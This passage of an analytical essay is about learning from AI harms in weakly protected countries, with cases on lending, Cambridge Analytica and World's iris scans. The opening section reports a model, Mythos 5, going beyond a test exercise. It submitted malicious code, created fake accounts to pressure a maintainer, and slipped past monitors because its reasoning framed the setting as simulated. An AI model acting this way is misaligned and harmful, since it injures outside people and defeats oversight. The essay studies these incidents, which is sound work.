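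The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a separate incident in July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

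*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Tests of other companies' models gave similar results.

These incidents were unrelated to lightly regulated markets, and they produced better evidence about agents than any of the market cases could. The testers had a record of each step, and they could change one detail and run the model again. Researchers can't test how events in Myanmar in 2017 would have gone with a different news feed.

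Tests before release can also miss misconduct this severe. Anthropic's did, partly because it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the newer models' results because the setting was in fact simulated this time. But Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real.

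The gap in Anthropic's checks is a good reason to collect reports from real use, where people create situations that testers did not think of. But it gives no reason to prefer reports from Nairobi to reports from Berlin, except where people in Nairobi use the model differently.

### What could carry over

Poorly chosen objectives cause trouble in both old and new systems. Phone lenders trained their models to predict repayment and left out borrowers' hardship. In Anthropic's exercises, the instructions specified what the model should retrieve but not which systems were off limits. In both cases, people specified a target and omitted something they cared about. But a credit model only ranks applicants and cannot look for new ways to get them to pay. Mythos 5 kept looking for another route whenever one failed, and no one could have predicted that from loan records, however many they had.

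The lack of any effective appeal should persist almost unchanged with more capable AI, because it depends on how a company is organised. Anthony and colleagues describe multinational technology firms that keep their policy and responsible-AI teams at headquarters, often in the United States, while their regional offices handle sales and operations. Someone in India or Kenya who complains about an algorithm reaches staff who have no authority over it. A more capable model might also make more decisions that people need to contest.

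Companies can also ignore early signs of trouble, whatever their product. Facebook had years of warnings about Myanmar. Anthropic had seen and publicly reported milder forms of both recklessness and biased reasoning before the 2026 incidents. Reporting them was a considerable improvement, but the company still did not anticipate how serious they could become. Companies also still have incentives to expand, as the untested systems in Nigeria and Ghana show.

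The market cases provide very little evidence about capability or autonomy. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and none of the narrow systems could plan anything for that long. Uber's test car drove itself, but it could only steer, brake and accelerate.

Concealment by software is also missing from the earlier cases, although companies withheld data and a safety driver gave a false account. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents. There is still reason to keep looking, because the fake accounts in AISI's test were meant to deceive an outsider. And when Anthropic tried new automated monitors on the record of Mythos 5's worst incident, the monitors missed it because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the setting as simulated. Only tests of capable models can show whether they would deliberately hide misconduct.

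### How much one report should change an estimate

Suppose a hospital reports that a chatbot sold in many countries has given a patient dangerous advice. The fault could lie in the product, in which case other countries should worry, or in something local, such as how the hospital set it up. Bayes' rule gives the right way to update an estimate as reports arrive:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

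likelihood ratio = chance of the report if the fault is in the product ÷ chance of the report if it is not

Suppose an analyst puts the odds of a product fault at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, before a hospital reports bad advice from the software. Such reports are fairly common even when the product is sound, because hospitals often set software up badly. If the chance of the report is 30% with a product fault and 20% without one, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Then a hospital in another country, with different staff and its own installation, reports the same bad advice. The chance of this second report is 40% with a product fault and 5% without one, so its likelihood ratio is 8.

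| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a product fault | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| First hospital's report | 1.5 | 1.5 to 4 | 27% |
| Second hospital's independent report | 8 | 12 to 4 | 75% |

The second report matters more because it is hard to explain without a product fault, not because it came second. If the reports had arrived in the opposite order, the probability would have risen from 20% to 67% and then to 75%. A detailed investigation of a single harm can provide as much evidence as a second report. After the Tempe crash, the car's records ruled out most other explanations of what its software had done.

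The calculation goes wrong if the reports are not independent. If the second hospital had merely repeated what it read about the first, its report would have been equally likely with or without a product fault, so the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 27%. If the same contractor had installed the chatbot badly in both hospitals, the second report would be easy to explain without a product fault. Its ratio might fall to 2, which would raise the probability from 27% to 43%.

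Counting news articles is a common way to make this mistake. An analyst who treated four articles about the first hospital as four separate harms would multiply by 1.5 four times and reach 56% based on one patient. Duplicate entries in incident databases make this error easy.

A lack of reports is also evidence, but only where people would have reported a problem. Suppose there is a 75% probability that the product is at fault, and then we find that none of five other countries using the chatbot has reported a problem. If a product fault had a 30% chance of producing a report in each country, and there would be no reports without a fault, the probability falls to about 34%. If the chance of a report was only 5%, the probability falls only to about 70%. A clean record from a country where few people record AI harms should therefore provide little reassurance.

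If there is a 75% chance that today's chatbot has a fault, and an even chance that the developer would carry it over into the next model, the chance that the next model has the same fault is about 38%. This calculation doesn't cover new faults that come with greater capability, because neither report is any more likely if such faults are coming.

### Carrying a result from one population to another

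Even if the fault is definitely in the product, its effects can differ greatly between places. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of when researchers can apply a result from one population to another, which they call transportability. In the simplest case, the researcher measures the result separately for each group in the first population and then weights the groups by their shares in the second:

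failure rate in the new place = sum over groups of (failure rate in the group × the group's share in the new place)

Suppose a model's safeguards fail on 2% of harmful requests in English and 20% of those in Hausa. If 80% of harmful requests in Kano are in Hausa and the rest are in English, the overall failure rate there is 16.4%. If only 1% of those in London are in Hausa, the rate there is about 2.2%. Applying Kano's overall rate to London would therefore overestimate London's rate more than sevenfold. But someone who looked only at London's rate could miss that the safeguards fail ten times as often for harmful requests in Hausa as for those in English.

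The formula works only if the failure rate within each language is the same in both cities. It would give the wrong answer if the developer ran an extra filter in Britain, or if people in London mixed Hausa with English in ways the model handled differently. Researchers can divide people into the right groups only if they know enough about how the failure happens.

The method also fails if the second population includes a group that is absent from the first. Anthony and colleagues describe how Tanzania's government wanted to use AI to help decide which roads to repair. More than 95% of the country's roads are partially paved dirt roads, but the available algorithms had been trained on smooth roads in the United States and Europe. Reweighting the old data could not help, so the government worked with researchers to label pictures of Tanzanian roads and train a new model. Using phone lending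 records to predict how autonomous agents will behave has the same problem, because the records include no system that acted on its own for hours.

### Whether many small harms can add up to a catastrophe

The arguments so far use past harms as evidence about a larger future one. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that smaller harms, of the kind people usually call ethical or social risks, could build up until they pass a critical threshold and result in an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The conventional view is that such a catastrophe would come from a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On Kasirzadeh's view, a wave of hate speech or unpayable debt could be part of the catastrophe, whether or not it predicts anything.

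Toby Ord, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, uses "catastrophe" more narrowly. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he reserves the word for a single decisive event and excludes a combination of events that is "bad in sum". This is partly a disagreement about definitions, and a slow decline could leave people just as badly off as a single event.

There is a more substantial objection, which is that societies repair damage. Courts compensate victims, parliaments change laws and companies withdraw bad products, so harms need not pile up. A simple model shows why this matters:

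damage next year = damage this year × (1 − share repaired) + new harm

If new harm adds 10 units of damage a year and society repairs 20% of the total each year, the damage levels off at 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 units, however long the harms continue. If society repairs only 5% a year, the damage levels off at 200 units. If institutions collapse at 150 units, the same yearly harm eventually causes collapse in the second society but never in the first.

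The accumulative view is most convincing for harms that weaken a society's ability to repair itself, such as damage to courts, elections or the press. Most harms in the lending and ride-hailing cases were serious for the people involved but did not weaken that ability, and Kenya and India did respond with new rules, though late. Facebook's role in Myanmar fits the view better, because a campaign on the platform helped turn people against a minority that the country's own army was attacking. However, nobody has measured how much Facebook contributed.

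Abungu and colleagues give a reason to expect slower repair in many poorer countries, where regulators have little money or expertise and courts are often open to political pressure. Researchers could measure repair by recording, for each harm, how long it took to stop and what share of the victims got any redress. They could then check whether those figures get worse as more AI systems come into use.

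## The ethics of learning from harm where protection is weak

People elsewhere can learn from a harm that should never have happened. *Decolonial AI* places software testing in countries with weak law within a long history of experiments on people with little power. It cites medical research in British colonies and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated. It accuses companies of ethics dumping, which here means choosing such countries because their law is weak.

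The paper contrasts this with "ethics shirking", which means doing no more to protect people than the law requires. Shirking is easier to prove because it doesn't require showing why a company chose a country. It can also happen at home, and two of the paper's examples come from rich countries. New Zealand's government first aimed a predictive child-welfare system at Māori families, and the American data firm Palantir ran predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval. The underlying complaint is about testing on people with little power to refuse, and such people live in every country.

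### Cambridge Analytica in Nigeria and Kenya

The paper's main example of ethics dumping is Cambridge Analytica, for which it relies on a 2018 book by the Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola. There is considerable evidence of misconduct in Nigeria. BusinessDay reports that the British parliament received a graphically violent video, made by the firm for the 2015 election, which claimed that the opposition candidate, Muhammadu Buhari, would brutally impose sharia law. Osman reports that Christopher Wylie, the firm's former research director, testified that it also used an Israeli intelligence company, Black Cube, to hack Buhari's medical records and private emails. Black Cube called the allegations a "flagrant lie". The British parliament's Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, which heard Wylie, gave the matter its own section in *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2018).

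However, a frightening video and stolen emails do not test a predictive algorithm. The evidence from Kenya is thinner. According to The Wire's *UK House of Commons Report on Disinformation and ‘Fake News’ Mentions India*, executives told undercover reporters that they had worked on Uhuru Kenyatta's campaigns in 2013 and 2017. Only the 2013 campaign could have been a test for the 2016 votes in Britain and the United States. But the executives thought they were talking to a potential client and had good reason to boast.

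Neither African country had a general data protection law at the time, which gave the firm an opportunity but does not show why it went there. The United States had no such federal law either. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), found that the firm had bought huge amounts of commercially available data, mainly about American voters. One estimate put the total at over 130 billion data points. A firm that could buy so much data in the United States had little need to go to Nigeria to avoid data law. The best evidence of motive is the firm's plan, in its last months, to move its data offshore to avoid the ICO, though it closed before it could do so. The plan shows that the firm was willing to look for weaker supervision, but it concerned data storage and came after the African elections.

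There is also little sign that Cambridge Analytica reused tools from its work in Africa. The ICO found that the firm took no part in Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership beyond some early enquiries. The closest link is AggregateIQ, a Canadian company associated with the firm. Osman reports that AggregateIQ was hired to spread anti-Muslim videos in Nigeria, and it later placed Facebook advertisements for the Vote Leave campaign. But the ICO found that Vote Leave supplied the data and AggregateIQ used Facebook's standard tools. In the United States, Cambridge Analytica combined data it bought with Facebook data obtained by an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, and built its models mostly with off-the-shelf software.

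These findings do not clear the firm. Byline Times (2020) objected that the press had misreported a letter of limited scope as an exoneration. The ICO was investigating how the firm used data, not African elections. Several senior figures refused interviews, and some of the devices the ICO seized were encrypted or damaged. If the firm did reuse a method from Nigeria, the ICO could easily have missed it.

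It is also doubtful that the tools worked. ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims* reports that the regulator, the ICO, considered the models exaggerated and probably inaccurate. The ICO also found that the firm's own staff worried about its public claims. Buhari won the Nigerian election anyway. But the firm could have wronged Nigerians even if its methods failed, because a video of people being dismembered can terrify voters without changing their votes.

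The example is good evidence that a foreign firm behaved badly in a poorly protected election, but weak evidence that it was beta-testing algorithms there. *Decolonial AI* also asks why the firm's conduct drew international attention only after it affected Western democracies, a question that matters whether or not the firm was testing anything.

### World's iris scans

World, formerly Worldcoin, is a better-documented case. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded its developer, Tools for Humanity, which has companies in the United States and Germany. World offers a digital credential, World ID, meant to prove that an account belongs to a unique human being. A device called the Orb takes high-resolution photographs of a person's eyes, and software converts the iris pattern into a code and compares it with everyone else's. If nothing matches, the person gets a World ID and, in many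 countries, some cryptocurrency.

The comparison gets harder as the system grows. If two different people's codes have a probability f of matching by mistake, and N people have already registered, then:

probability of wrongly rejecting a new person = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

Suppose f, the chance that the system mistakes one person's iris for another's in a single comparison, is one in 10 million. With 10,000 people registered, the system wrongly rejects about one newcomer in 1,000. With 10 million registered, it wrongly rejects 63% of newcomers. This gives the developer a good technical reason to collect many irises before a worldwide launch, but not a reason to collect them from poor people.

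The developer told Kenya's data protection commissioner that the project's first stage was a "Field Test or Machine Learning Phase", according to the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). The commissioner described what followed in her evidence to the court. Her office discovered in March 2022 that the company was collecting Kenyans' data and sending it abroad. In June it told the company to restrict processing for 60 days or until it could give a clear legal basis. The company stopped using the Orb but kept its app running, and in September its lawyers said processing would go ahead. The commissioner's office nevertheless registered the German company the next day and the American one in April 2023. In May 2023 it told both to immediately stop collecting sensitive data.

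World launched publicly in July 2023, and Kenyans could get tokens worth about 7,000 shillings ($50) for an iris scan. The government suspended the project in August, and the data protection commissioner cancelled the registrations in September. Kenya had passed its data protection law in 2019, so the problem was slow and inconsistent enforcement.

In May 2025 the High Court ruled that the companies had breached Kenyans' right to privacy. It found that they had processed data without an adequate impact assessment or valid consent, and had unlawfully sent it abroad. The companies replied that participation was voluntary and informed, and that they had submitted an assessment in June 2022. The court ordered them to destroy the data within seven days under the commissioner's supervision. Katiba Institute, one of five groups that brought the case, later welcomed the deletion.

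Regulators in other countries have also acted against World.

| Date | Place | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | Kenya | Data commissioner tells the company to restrict processing |
| April 2023 | Germany | Bavarian regulator opens an investigation |
| August 2023 | Kenya | Government suspends the project |
| March 2024 | Spain | Regulator orders a halt of up to three months |
| December 2024 | Germany | Bavarian regulator requires explicit consent and a way to delete data |
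| May 2025 | Indonesia | Government suspends World's registration |
| May 2025 | Kenya | High Court orders the companies to destroy the data |
| February 2026 | Spain | Regulator issues a warning before a planned relaunch |
| June 2026 | Colombia | Regulator's order to close the operation becomes final |

Kenya's commissioner was asking questions a year before the Bavarian investigation began, but those questions do not seem to have prompted it. The Bavarian Data Protection Authority (BayLDA, 2025) attributes its investigation to a request from the French regulator. BayLDA reprimanded World's foundation for storing iris codes as plain text for almost ten months. The database probably included Kenyans, since the system compares each newcomer with everyone already registered. BayLDA's press release, *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024), reports that the company planned to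 appeal.

Biometric Update's *Spain is the latest country to block Worldcoin over data protection concerns* reports complaints that the company behind Worldcoin gave people too little information, scanned minors and offered no way to withdraw consent. The company later redesigned its system and planned to reopen in Barcelona. It said that the Orb would anonymise the data and that users would keep their biometric records on their phones. The regulator, AEPD (2026), doubted that users would have full control of records held in the company's own app. It also wanted the company to assess whether a method without biometrics would be enough. The regulator warned only that the plan might break the law, but MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026) reports that the relaunch was postponed.

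World does not fit the definition of ethics dumping neatly, because it also scanned people in Germany and Spain, and European regulators objected to some of the same practices. Some evidence points the other way. At its 2023 launch, World did not offer its tokens to people in the United States, where the rules on cryptocurrency were unsettled, though those rules concern financial products rather than iris scans. The clearest contrast is that the company continued in Kenya despite the commissioner's directions, whereas in Spain it described its plans to the regulator in advance and then postponed them. However, the company may simply have become more careful between 2022 and 2026.

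### Whether people who took the money consented

People can give valid consent even when they are paid. Employers pay people to do risky jobs, and researchers pay volunteers in clinical trials. CIOMS, a body founded by the World Health Organization and UNESCO, allows payment in its international guidelines for health research but warns against sums so large that people take part against their better judgement. Ethicists call such offers undue inducement. They differ from coercion because they give a person another option instead of using a threat to take one away.

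The Kenyan court objected to the payment, saying the project was "luring desperate and poor Kenyans with cryptocurrency tokens". It also found the disclosures vague or insufficient, and said that Orb operators often installed the app and accepted its terms on users' behalf. The findings about disclosure and consent are more damaging. People might reasonably sell a scan for $50 if they understand what an iris code is and who could misuse it, but they cannot make that judgement, however much they are paid, if they have never seen the terms.

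Colombia's regulator took a similar view of payment. *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation* (Moss, 2026) quotes it as saying that consent "cannot be conditioned on economic incentives that affect a person's will". Taken literally, that would rule out almost any payment large enough to matter. In Spain, the company planned to replace tokens with benefits such as digital subscriptions. Those are still incentives, but a subscription is less likely to sway a person short of food than something they can sell.

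Consent also has to be reversible, which is difficult for a system that must keep a record of everyone it has scanned. World's foundation told the Bavarian authority that relying on consent would "fatally defeat the purpose" of World ID. If people could delete their codes, they might register again and get a second identity. This is a real engineering problem, but the ability to withdraw matters more for an iris scan than for a password because people cannot replace their irises if something goes wrong.

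In many other early deployments, people were never asked to consent to a test. Borrowers whose loans a lender approved at random, and readers in Facebook's Explore feed test, did not know they were part of an experiment. In some cases, individual consent could not have been enough. A borrower cannot consent for everyone in their contact list, and a voter cannot opt out of an election in which other people have seen a threatening video.

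### Exploitation that leaves both sides better off

A deal can be fully voluntary, benefit both sides and still be unfair. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer called this mutually advantageous exploitation. Two sums describe it:

participant's gain = payment − lowest payment they would accept

company's gain = value of the data to the company − payment

Suppose a scan is worth $100 to a company. A student in Munich would want at least $40 for it, and a street trader in Nairobi, who needs cash for tomorrow's stock, would accept $5. At $50, the student gains $10 and the trader gains $45. If the company pays the trader only $10, she still gains $5, but her poverty lets the company gain $90 instead of $50.

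Anyone who wants to protect her faces a dilemma. Raising the payment reduces the exploitation by giving her a fairer share, but it makes undue inducement more likely because she will be more tempted to ignore the risks. A better explanation of the risks, with time to think and a simple way to delete the data, would improve her consent without reducing her pay.

Some philosophers doubt that such deals can be wrong. The company is free to stay out of Kenya, which would leave the trader with nothing, so they don't see how offering her a deal she prefers could be worse. One answer is that people who choose to deal with one another take on duties they would not otherwise have. An employer need not hire anyone, but if she does, she is not entitled to pay as little as hungry people will accept. The objection is still a good reason to prefer improving the terms to banning the deal.

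The deal may also fail to leave the participant better off. A leaked iris code could harm her years after she has spent the money, and she has to judge that risk with much less information than the company has.

Testing can also be unfair between countries, because people in one may bear the risks while people in another get the finished product. In July 2026 the foundation behind World raised $52.5 million to bring World ID to organisations, consumers and AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). Less than six weeks earlier, Colombia had permanently barred it from processing data there. Colombians who helped build the network can no longer use it, though that is because their own regulator judged the operation unlawful.

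### What research ethics would require

Medical researchers have faced these problems for decades. The Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964 and last revised in 2024, allows research on people in vulnerable situations only if it responds to their health needs and they stand to benefit. Researchers must also work with less vulnerable people where they can, unless leaving the vulnerable out would deepen their disadvantage. When research crosses borders, ethics committees in both countries must approve it. The CIOMS guidelines add that people injured by a study should get free treatment and compensation, and that sponsors should plan to make any successful product available where they tested it.

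These rules did not apply to World because an iris scan for a digital credential is not medical research. If they had, the company would have had to explain why it needed Kenyan volunteers and what Kenyans would gain. Most of the other companies in this history were not doing medical research either, although Penda was.

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel argued in 2016 that this distinction misses the point. He considers a technology experimental if people have too little experience using it to predict its benefits and risks. Introducing it into society is then an experiment, whatever the company calls it. He proposed 16 conditions for conducting such experiments acceptably. The table applies eight of them to World in Kenya.

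| Condition | World in Kenya |
| --- | --- |
| No other reasonable way to learn about the risks | Doubtful, since the company could have begun with volunteers who were better protected |
| Gradual expansion | A field test came first, but the public launch followed while the regulator still objected |
| Willingness to stop | The company paused the Orb in 2022, then said processing would continue |
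| Participants know what is happening | The court found the information inadequate |
| Approval by a democratically legitimate body | The regulator registered the companies but rejected their legal grounds for processing |
| Participants can withdraw | World's Kenyan agent said they could, but the Bavarian regulator later had to order a proper deletion procedure |
| Extra protection for vulnerable people | Amnesty International Kenya (2025) says the project targeted vulnerable communities |
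| Harm is reversible or compensated | The court ordered deletion but awarded no compensation |

Van de Poel's 16 conditions are more useful than individual consent for technologies that affect whole communities, because they also require that a legitimate public body has agreed and that someone can stop the experiment. But they include no formula for weighing one failure against another. A company could meet 12 of them and still be acting indefensibly if one of the four it failed was the ability to stop the experiment.

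### Replies to the critics

Keeping a useful product away from people also harms them, though the victims are harder to see. Suppose a medical tool would prevent 30 serious errors in every 10,000 visits and cause 10. Delaying it for a year in clinics with 100,000 visits would avoid the 100 errors it would cause but allow the 300 it would prevent, a net increase of 200. The Declaration of Helsinki now requires researchers to weigh the harms of excluding vulnerable groups against the harms of including them.

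Nobody knows how many errors a tool will prevent or cause before testing it. If the figures were reversed, with 10 errors prevented and 30 caused, an immediate launch would do the damage that delay did in the original example. This reply is therefore a much better argument for a quick, well-monitored trial than for an unrestricted launch. It is also weaker for some products than others. A patient benefits from a correct diagnosis at once, but apart from the tokens, the value of an early World ID depended on other services accepting it.

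Outsiders can also be paternalistic. A campaigner in London who wants to stop a Nairobi trader from selling a scan has to explain why the trader cannot decide for herself. The High Court's description of "desperate and poor Kenyans" could also be called paternalistic. But the people who objected to World in Kenya were mostly Kenyan groups and officials using Kenyan law, so the case cannot fairly be dismissed as foreign interference. Insisting on a clear explanation is not paternalistic, because it helps people choose for themselves, but forbidding a well-informed adult to accept the money is much harder to justify.

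Countries may reasonably choose lighter rules than Europe's. A country with few hospitals or banks has more to gain from a new product, and its government may accept more risk to get it. That argument deserves respect when a legislature has considered the risk and its decision can be challenged. It fails when a company ignores existing rules, as the court found in Kenya. It also fails when nobody made a decision, or when a government does not represent the people in danger, as Myanmar's army did not represent the Rohingya.

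### Causing harm, using it and ignoring it

Exposing people to danger in order to learn from the result is ethically different from studying a harm that has already happened. A company that deliberately uses a launch as a test should have to justify the risk in advance, and van de Poel's conditions are a good guide to what it should show. Researchers who examine old loan records or a crash report create no new danger of that kind, though they still owe the victims privacy and an accurate account. Using the evidence is usually better than ignoring it, because a warning could protect other people from the same harm.

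A company can move from studying a harm to causing it without launching anything new. Suppose a lender finds that its model is trapping some borrowers in debt. It can fix the model and learn from the records of past harm. But if it leaves the model running for another six months to collect more data, it is harming people in order to learn, even though it never planned an experiment.

A stopping rule set before launch makes that drift less likely. Suppose a lender and its regulator agree that a trial may leave no more than 5% of borrowers in serious distress. With 200 borrowers, that means at most 10 cases on average. They could agree to pause at 16, since a true rate of 5% would produce 16 or more cases only about 4% of the time. Someone who cares mainly about total benefit would set the limit by weighing the distress against what other borrowers gain. Someone who puts consent first would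 also stop if the lender discovered a danger it had not told borrowers about, however few had suffered from it. On either view, the lender should not be the only one able to stop the trial, because it profits from continuing.

The same views differ more sharply over compensation. If consent is what matters, a person who knowingly accepted a risk has a weaker claim than one whom the company misled. Fairness would require paying both, because other people benefit from what is learned from their injuries. CIOMS takes the fairness approach for medical research, and it seems right for product tests too, since few users can judge the risks of a new system. Basing compensation only on lost wages would give companies one more reason to test in poor countries, where injuring someone would cost them less.

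Findings should go first to the people who faced the risk and to regulators wherever the product is on sale. The Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to publish negative results as well as positive ones. A company may have good reasons to withhold personal data or details that would help an attacker, but those reasons don't justify hiding how often its system fails. Publication should matter most to those who defend early launches on the ground that delay causes deaths, because an unpublished failure can lead to deaths in the next country where the system is used.

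Much of this evidence depends on people who take risks to provide it. Wylie could testify before a parliament with reporters watching, but a driver or content moderator who complains may lose the only job available. Kenyan law made reporting harder still, because only people whose data a company had processed could complain formally to the data commissioner. The High Court let the five groups sue even though none of them had been scanned, so no individual had to put their name to the case. Other countries could easily copy that rule. Regulators in a company's home country could also accept confidential reports from abroad.

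World also shows how protecting victims can conflict with preserving evidence. According to Kenya Law (2024), the data commissioner asked a court to secure the Kenyan data while investigations continued. A court later ordered the data destroyed. That was the right remedy for people who had never validly agreed to give up their data, but it means outsiders can no longer examine the data. The order did not mention any software the company may have improved with the scans. A regulator could record how many people the company scanned, how old they were and how often the system made mistakes, without keeping any iris codes.

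Katiba Institute's director, Nora Mbagathi, complained that Africans are treated as "an extractable data source". Local control of records of AI failures would address part of that complaint, provided that independent researchers could also see them, since a government may want to hide its own failures. The argument for local control is strongest in countries that choose lighter rules, because they accept more risk in return for some benefit and need the records to tell whether the benefit was worth the added risk.
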